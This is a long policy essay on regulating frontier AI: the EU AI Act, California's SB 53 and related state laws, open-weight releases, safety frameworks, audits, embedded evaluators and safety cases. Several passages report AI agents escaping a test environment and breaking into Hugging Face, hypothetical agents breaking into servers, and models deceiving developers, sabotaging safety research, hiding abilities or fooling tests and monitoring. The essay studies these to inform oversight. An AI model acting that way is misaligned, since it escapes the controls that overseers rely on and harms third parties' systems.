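The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, and a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. A provider can avoid these obligations by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If a French software firm builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the European Commission considers the French firm the model's provider. This ensures that someone is answerable for the model when the product reaches Europeans, but it gives the duties to a company that never saw the training data.

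The American proposals are also written to apply broadly. The FRONTIER Act covers developers in interstate or foreign commerce. The institute's bill applies if the model harms a resident of the state or if anyone gains access to it from within the state. Enforcement is harder. A foreign company that earns money from American customers has a reason to pay its fines, but one that publishes weights free of charge from abroad has much less to lose by ignoring them.

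### What a developer can do after releasing weights

A developer that has published a model's weights can still take down its own download page, ask other websites to remove their copies, warn users about a flaw and publish a corrected version. But it can't see what people ask the model, switch off a copy on somebody else's computer, or make anyone install the correction.

The developer of a released model can use the licence to forbid dangerous uses, and the European Commission accepts proportionate safety terms in licences it treats as open-source. A reputable company will probably obey these terms, but a ransomware gang won't. In the EU, developers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare some of the usual documentation unless the model has systemic risk. The site that hosts the weights doesn't count as the model's provider.

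Closed models can pose a milder version of the same problem. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told a British parliamentary committee that the company doesn't always control its models when someone else makes them available, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. In those cases, though, an identifiable business runs the model, and the developer or a court can contact it.

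The hardest question about open weights is whether the foreseeable removal of safeguards should count against the developer. The argument for counting it is that the developer knows some users will remove the model's refusals, knows that this is cheap, and could have sold access instead. A court applying the institute's bill would consider how well the safeguards resist removal by fine-tuning and whether the developer tested this before release. The court would still have to find the model defective before anyone owed compensation.

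Opponents of holding the original developer liable argue that the person who removes the safeguards and commits the crime is an adult who made a deliberate choice. They also argue that if no safeguard can reliably survive fine-tuning, even a careful developer can avoid liability only by not publishing the model. A liability rule would then effectively ban the open release of capable models, though no legislature had voted for a ban.

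A narrower position avoids much of this dispute. Before release, a developer could assume that the safeguards won't last, test the model without them, and base the decision to publish on the result. Losing the safeguards matters little if the model can't do anything very dangerous without them. If it can, the developer shouldn't rely on refusals that it expects others to remove. A legislature could require this approach whatever it decides about compensation.

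### The case for open release

Supporters of open weights can point to benefits that no closed model offers. Outside researchers can examine and alter the model itself, which is valuable for safety research as well as for commerce. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Small companies can build on a strong model without a competitor's permission. The AI Act's recitals also mention open models' contribution to research, innovation and economic growth.

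Control by the developer also has drawbacks. When the American government shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in the summer of 2026, the company's customers had to wait, but nobody could have withdrawn a model they had already downloaded. Safeguards on closed models also hinder people defending computer systems, as OpenAI warned about Astra. People who think a few companies or governments are likely to abuse their control over AI will see it as an advantage that downloaded models cannot be recalled.

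These arguments are strong for most models but weaker for a model that could help a novice kill thousands of people. Publishing such a model can't be undone, while a developer that waits can still publish it later. So the disagreement is mostly about which models are that dangerous and how soon everyone will have them anyway.

### The lag behind closed models

Open models have usually trailed the best closed ones by months. If the lag is six months, then when a closed model gains a new and dangerous ability, the public has about six months' warning before people can run something similar without restrictions. If an open model matched Astra in March 2027, six months after Astra's release, everyone would have the cyber abilities that OpenAI at first reserved for a small group of testers, and OpenAI would not be able to monitor their use.

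Defenders can use the interval to find and repair flaws, but how much it helps them depends on how quickly they work. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that discovering vulnerabilities protects key services only when somebody can identify the affected systems and deploy fixes.

The lag also creates a problem for compute thresholds. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations is above the American threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds a year, as in the earlier illustration, an open model with the same ability would need about 8.7 × 10^25 operations six months later, which is below the threshold. The law would then cover only the closed model, even though its developer can still switch it off and nobody can switch off the open one.

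The EU's test for systemic risk can fail in the same way, because the European Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" doesn't mean a fixed level. The developer of an open model six months behind the most advanced models could argue that its model no longer qualifies. The developer would have to provide the evidence, and the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt the model. Rejecting that argument is especially sensible for open models, because anyone can retrain their weights.

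An open model adds risk unless criminals can already get the same help from a closed model with its refusals and monitoring in place. Some developers will say it adds none if a closed model can already do the same things, but that ignores these safeguards. For open weights, a fixed level of dangerous ability is probably the best trigger, because it applies no matter how little the developer spent to reach it or who reached it first.

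### What the House of Commons committee proposed

The committee's report, published on 18 November 2026, lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in British AI policy. The committee was particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. It expects such models to spread through the British economy, but most developers of the leading models are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

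The committee called for stronger safeguards for such releases as part of an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants independently scrutinised safety assessments before anyone deploys a high-risk system, and a fresh assessment after any material change in the system's capabilities, safeguards or use. It also wants a new regulator that could delay or prohibit deployment, and it wants the government to clarify who is responsible for what along the supply chain.

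Control over open-weight models depends almost entirely on the assessment before release, because the regulator could later order British companies to stop offering a model but couldn't recall the copies. The rule about material changes also works only if somebody reports the change. A British company that retrains a model for its customers might do so, but a person who removes the safeguards at home has good reason not to.

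None of this would stop a developer abroad from publishing weights that people in Britain can download. To address this, the committee wants ministers to publish within three months their objectives for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, including cooperation on high-risk releases, and to assess the options for a treaty.

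## Duties to test, publish and report, and how they are checked

The American state laws mostly require large developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They also require reports on new models and serious incidents. The three states share a template, so a single release under California's SB 53 covers most of what American developers have to do.

### One release in California

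Suppose the San Francisco company from the earlier example trains its next model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had $2 billion in revenue last year. It is then a large frontier developer and, under the statute as AGORA reproduces it, must publish a safety framework on its website describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its use of outside assessors, and the security of weights it hasn't released. The word "approaches" is loose enough that a company that never hires outside assessors could arguably comply by saying so.

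SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework but doesn't prescribe particular tests or ways of securing model weights, so those duties depend on what the company wrote. A company that commits to keeping unreleased weights on machines without an internet connection is in breach if an engineer copies them to an internet-connected laptop. If it had committed only to "appropriate security", it could argue that the copying was allowed.

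For six weeks, only the company's staff use the model. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Six weeks can easily fall between two quarterly summaries, so the state might first hear of the model after it has gone on sale. The public doesn't see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

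Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. None of this requires testing the model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. A system card can serve as the report. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

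A month later the agent guesses the supplier's password, and the woman ends up in hospital. If that counts as a loss of control causing bodily injury, the developer has 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, perhaps because the agent is now restarting servers at other pharmacies, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Both deadlines start when the developer makes the discovery, and SB 53 doesn't require the second company to pass on what it knows. Members of the public can also file reports, so the state might first learn of the incident from the hospital.

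The state might also learn of a problem from an employee. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act, and may not punish them for doing so. It must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with its directors every quarter. If a protected employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Other employees, such as sales staff, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

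Finally, the company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about its compliance with the framework. The statute excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking the framework. As written, the statute therefore gives a company no defence for a breach that resulted from honestly misreading its own framework.

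### What New York and Illinois change

New York cuts the main deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. The state will learn of incidents sooner but in less detail. After three days, the San Francisco company might know only that a server had restarted. New York's supervisory office could also use its rule-making power to require more specific frameworks without a new statute.

Illinois also requires annual independent audits, which can catch a company that falsely claims to have run a test. It is harder for auditors to catch a framework that omits the test, because they would need authority to judge the framework itself.

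### The European duties

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act places four duties on providers of models with systemic risk, whether or not they have promised to carry them out. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack.

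Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the Commission's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The Code's safety and security chapter supplies the detail that Article 55 lacks.

| Duty | California SB 53 | EU AI Act, for a company that signs the Code |
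|---|---|---|
| Framework | Developer chooses the content under ten headings and publishes it | Developer writes it to the Code's criteria and gives it to the AI Office |
| Report on a new model | Public, by release | To the AI Office, normally before the model goes on the market |
| Outside evaluation | Developer describes its own approach | Required, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for a failed search for qualified evaluators |
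| First report of a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In Europe, companies still write their own frameworks, but a regulator can compare the result with an outside standard. The public learns less, because most of the documents go to the AI Office, and signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to deal with the risks. Signing is also voluntary, and a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, has to show another way that it meets Article 55.

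### Rules that developers write for themselves

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. The paper appeared after Illinois passed its law, so the objection covers audits too. ARI argues that developers who might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules that bind them.

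Some of SB 53 escapes this objection. The incident deadlines, the whistleblower protections and the ban on misleading statements apply to a large developer whatever its framework contains. But testing, safeguards and security are the parts that would actually make a model safer, and there the company's own promises settle nearly everything. ARI is right about the American laws. Its claim is too broad if it includes the EU, since Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, though regulators have had the power to enforce that only since August. (How much mitigation is enough is a separate problem.)

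The state laws also give companies a reason to make vague promises. Suppose one company promises not to release a model until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to break its safeguards, and another promises to "consider external testing as appropriate". If both release after 100 hours of testing, only the first has broken the law.

The best recent defence of the approach is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It starts from the dilemma that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early, because AI changes so quickly, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 tries to address this by producing evidence. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own risk management and publish the reasoning behind it. Government bodies then check the companies'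 claims, and later laws can draw on the findings. Bommasani and colleagues had set out the same "trust but verify" principle before the bill passed.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench supports part of this argument. The test can no longer measure further improvement, and a company can replace an outdated test in its framework much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Public frameworks also let outsiders compare companies, and when one company makes a detailed commitment, others find it harder to claim that the same commitment is impossible.

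SB 53 is weaker on checking compliance than on setting duties. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California requires no audit, and its Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of assessments rather than the test data. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors partly concede the point, calling SB 53 a first step. They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

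One author has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, while Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is now at OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves. Its authors are no longer all outsiders to the system they describe, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

### What the frameworks contain

If companies write their own rules, much depends on how good those rules are. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of twelve companies. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and scored every company on each one.

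Their ideal framework starts with a risk tolerance, the probability and severity of harm the company is willing to accept. It then pairs a measure of danger with a measure of protection. The San Francisco company might commit that if the model can exploit 30 per cent of the flawed programs in a test, the safeguards must stop at least 99 per cent of expert attempts to misuse it. The company would have to explain why 99 per cent keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance, and pause if it couldn't reach that figure.

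No company came close. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18. Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on each criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best competitor on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
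| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column is the most useful for a regulator. A company could score three times the median by adopting only commitments that some competitor had already made, so a lack of scientific knowledge can't explain most of the gap. This is clearest in governance, where other industries have long experience. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and most had no executive dedicated to risk.

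The frameworks were weakest on finding risks nobody had thought of, where most companies scored close to zero. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining what risk the company would tolerate. Many left important decisions open with phrases such as "may consider", and it often wasn't clear who could veto a release. On the risk of losing control of a model, the frameworks mostly described research the companies hoped to do.

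The researchers scored whether a framework contained a commitment, and a company may do more or less than it promises. A score of 18 per cent doesn't mean that a company does 18 per cent of the necessary safety work. Scoring also involved judgment, and one of the researchers had helped to write the ideal that the frameworks were measured against. The researchers note, too, that nuclear power had decades to develop its practices. But the state laws enforce the written commitments, so the text is the right thing to grade for legal purposes.

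### How companies revise their promises

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, to publish the new version with a justification. It doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one or the justification to be sound.

Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead committed to publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

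There is a serious case for the change, because if one developer stops and its competitors carry on, the world gets the dangerous models anyway and the more careful company loses its influence over how people build them. But competition is also the most likely reason for a company to cut corners, so a pledge with an exception for competition stops binding the company when it is most needed. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. If each company allows itself to do whatever the others do, they can all relax their standards together without breaking a promise.

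The same study found that some companies had weakened commitments over time without a clear explanation, and that without a record of changes an outsider couldn't easily tell honest adaptation from backsliding. SB 53 is a modest improvement because it requires a company to publish the change and give a reason. Anthropic, which had the highest grade of the twelve, was still free to remove its most demanding promise. ARI claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

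### What an auditor needs to see

Suppose the San Francisco company claims that its safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts at misuse. An outsider with an ordinary account can try some attacks but can't tell whether the company ran one test or ran ten and published the best result. To find out, the outsider needs to see the logs and the test design and talk to the staff who ran the test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to the model's internals, records of training and of how the company allocates its computing power, minutes of decisions, and employees. Auditors would examine the company as a whole, including its internal use of models, because a well-behaved model can still do damage if the company doesn't monitor it.

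They recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels as a baseline for all frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. At the top level, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. For now, every audit of a frontier developer, including the first Illinois audits, relies to some degree on the company's word.

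Audits also go out of date, because a company may change a model, its safeguards or the software around them within days of the auditor's visit. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. A yearly audit like Illinois's suits things that change slowly, such as who may approve a release, but a model that the company updates every month would also need continuous monitoring.

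Payment is a long-standing problem in auditing because an auditor that expects to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Illinois's ban on fees tied to an audit's result doesn't stop a company from choosing a more lenient auditor the next year. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to prevent this, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They want a body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the one created for the auditors of American listed companies after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. They also call for an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors.

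ARI thinks the government should do AI assurance itself at first, because no independent market for it exists yet. It would let approved private firms take over gradually, with the government keeping the power to step in. Illinois has allowed until 2028 for that market to develop.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testing the model alone can't reveal. Apollo, itself an evaluator, has a stake in this argument because it hopes to do the work, but the July incident makes it hard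 to dismiss.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The White House accord later that month, with its promise of an external auditor or evaluator, was much weaker.

Anthropic has gone further towards keeping its pledge. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR began to receive employee-like access in October and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's independence is open to question because Anthropic will pay it directly and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's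 Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing against this kind of tie. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry hasn't settled its standards for funding, and it has discussed pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, including Apollo, METR and the research company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

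In an earlier pilot at OpenAI, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks from 21 July. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, always with an escort and on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

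Companies have secrets to protect, and an evaluator who moves between competitors could pass them on. But readers will trust a summary too much if they can't tell that something has been left out. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around the developer's specific safety claims. Outsiders would try to verify or refute these claims and report publicly on them, so readers could at least see which claims nobody had checked.

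Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC reporting carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53's whistleblower chapter might not have helped them anyway, because it protects disclosures to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators.

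### Penalties compared with revenue

Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, which is about $124,000 a minute.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time to earn it at $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| EU, 3 per cent of turnover | $1.95 billion | 11 days |

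The EU uses the previous financial year's turnover, so the real ceiling for a company growing this fast would be lower.

The cost of delay is a better comparison for the penalty, because a company avoids that cost by skipping a test. If a new model will bring in a tenth of the company's revenue, holding it back for a week costs $125 million in sales. That is 125 times California's maximum penalty, so a company that cared only about money would release the model and pay the penalty.

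Apart from any penalty, a finding that a company lied about its safety work could lose it customers and staff, and would help anyone suing it over an injury. California can also fine a company for each violation, but the statute has no rule for counting them. One broken promise might count as a single violation or as one for every model it affected. Even if the count is high, the fines look too small to change a large developer's behaviour by themselves.

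### Alleged breaches since January 2026

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the framework required safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

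OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified this in the report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and saw no ambiguity.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, and conceded that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world's benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. So OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the test and judged the result. It may have done so honestly, but a court would have to work through all of this before it could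 find a breach, and SB 53 gives judges no guidance on reading an ambiguous framework.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so the watchdog couldn't take the matter to court itself. No penalty appears to have followed.

The July break-in, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could perhaps have argued that the escape met this definition, but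 a company that read it in its own favour had no clear duty to report.

OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential data. The request was notable because OpenAI had opposed the state's earlier bill, though it came in the last days of the legislative session. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Newsom later signed two bills on AI safeguards, but it doesn't link either to OpenAI's request.

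On 16 November California sued OpenAI, after an investigation and a subpoena. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint makes two claims, neither of them directly under SB 53. One alleges unfair competition, including misleading statements about the safety of OpenAI's development and testing, and the other alleges a public nuisance. An unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute, so SB 53 could still be relevant to the case.

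The older laws probably suit the state better. They don't depend on the definition of a critical safety incident, and they let the attorney general ask the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The civil penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000.

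OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. The court hasn't yet ruled on any of the allegations.

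## How safe a model must be, and who may stop it

The American state laws mostly require developers to follow a process: write a framework, comply with it and report what happens. A developer can do all of this and still sell a dangerous model. Suppose a law required the San Francisco company to test how its agent behaves when it encounters a locked server and to publish the findings. The company could find that the agent breaks in nine times out of ten, publish that figure and lawfully release the agent.

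A duty to reach a result would instead forbid the company to sell an agent that breaks into other people's machines. The company would be in breach the first time its agent did so, no matter how many tests the company had run. This kind of rule addresses the harm directly, but it may require something nobody knows how to do, and it often takes effect only after somebody has been hurt. Most standards that legislators have drafted are a compromise: they set a level of care or safety and name someone to judge whether the developer has reached it.

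### Reasonable care in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of covered models to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, a standard from ordinary negligence law. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance", which developers feared might amount to a guarantee. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, changed the wording that August.

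Before training the model, the developer had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. Before releasing the model or putting it to practical use, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to add suitable safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer couldn't release the model. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and incident reports within 72 hours.

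It defined critical harms as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

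Negligence law has a rough formula for reasonable care, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is required if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It prevents $10 million in expected loss, so a reasonable developer would adopt it. Nobody knows those percentages, so under SB 1047 courts would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how it compared with those of rivals, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. The comparison with rivals would have made the standard stricter or looser as industry practice changed.

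Newsom's veto message mostly concerned which models the bill covered. He objected that coverage depended on a model's size and cost instead of where people used it. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

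Industry opponents objected that nobody could know what reasonable care meant for a technology with no settled safety practice, and that a court would decide with hindsight after a disaster. Wiener answered that developers already owe reasonable care under ordinary tort law. If he was right, the main novelty was that the attorney general could enforce the duty without waiting for a victim to sue. New York's original RAISE Act took a similar approach by barring the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the rewritten act dropped that ban.

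### The duty of care in the Senate talks

The idea came back in Washington two years later, when Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported the discussions, citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist. The secretary could ask before anything had gone wrong, and the developer would have to produce the evidence, whereas SB 1047 would have required the attorney general to prove a lack of care in court.

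Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's leading Democrat, made her concerns public in September and released her own principles on 7 October. She wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for frontier models, including for loss of control and for agents that escape their test environments. Government and outside testers would then test the models continuously.

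According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), Cantwell had no part in the bill that the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was preparing. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, favoured a role for "independent judges" of AI safety. The Democrats take over the Senate in January, and Cantwell could then chair the committee again, so her principles matter more now than when she released them. She hasn't yet decided how the government would enforce them.

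### Benefits that outweigh the risk

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill, instead defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. Independent verification organisations, which the new Under Secretary of Commerce would license, would apply this test to the largest developers and could see unredacted records at any time.

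This test is much weaker than reasonable care. The FRONTIER Act requires only that the world be better off with the model than without it, whereas Hand's formula tests whether one more precaution is worth its cost. In the example of the $5 million safeguard, the expected loss without it is 2 per cent of $1 billion, or $20 million. If the model's anticipated benefits are worth $20 billion, they are a thousand times larger than that loss, so the model passes and the developer need not pay for the safeguard. The model would pass even if the attack were certain, since the expected loss would then be $1 billion.

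The test could still stop a model that might cause a far larger disaster. With a one in 1,000 chance of a $100 trillion loss, the expected loss would be $100 billion, and the same model would fail. At one in 100,000, the expected loss would be $1 billion, and it would pass. Nobody can currently tell which of those probabilities is closer to the truth for a new model. The test also considers only totals, so it ignores that the people who bear the risk may get few of the benefits.

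It isn't clear that a developer must meet the standard. The bill requires very large developers to retain a verifier, but the Trahan summary describes the acceptable level as a benchmark for the verifier's assessment and mentions no separate duty to reach it. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock found a similar gap in the bill's predecessor, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that a developer could hire the auditor, open its records and then perhaps do nothing meaningful about the auditor's recommendations. Trahan's office had signalled that it might fix this.

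A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The difficult case is a model that the verifier considers inadequately protected but not imminently dangerous. The Under Secretary must write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, and these could partly fill this gap.

### Standards written by the government

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in August 2026, would let developers keep writing their own frameworks but have a federal regulator set minimum standards for what the frameworks must achieve. Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. ARI would never let private verifiers take over the second check.

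The regulator would revise the standards in regular cycles and could never lower the margin of safety. It would draw on what developers already do but could require more. Starting from current practice is practical because SaferAI's grading suggests that the regulator could demand a great deal in its first cycle just by requiring commitments that at least one company has already made.

If a developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI thinks development or deployment should halt until they resolve the dispute. An overcautious regulator could therefore stop a model by keeping the dispute open. The regulator would also need expert staff. The American centre for AI standards gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). ARI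 calls for dedicated funding and hiring powers. It would also end the scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### Safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed another approach, the safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. Britain began requiring safety cases for oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

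The San Francisco company might claim that its agent is safe enough to run small businesses' computers. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe several kinds of argument that it could use:

- The agent isn't capable of causing a catastrophe.
- The company's controls, such as monitoring and limited access, would stop the agent even if it tried.
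- The agent is capable of serious harm, but it can be trusted not to do it.

The company would have to support each claim it relied on, and a reviewer would look for the weakest step. If the argument needed three independent claims to be true and each was 95 per cent likely, it would have only an 86 per cent chance of holding. If any one claim were enough, having three would give much better protection, but only if they didn't fail together. For example, a model that can fool the company's tests may also be able to fool its monitoring.

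Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer and let it choose the best evidence for its own model. They can also become a formality. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official inquiry found that its safety case had missed the fatal hazard, largely because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe. A law requiring safety cases would still need a competent reviewer with the power to reject them, and somebody would have to decide what "safe enough" means.

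| Approach | What the developer must show | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Reasonable care to prevent critical harms | A court, if the attorney general sues |
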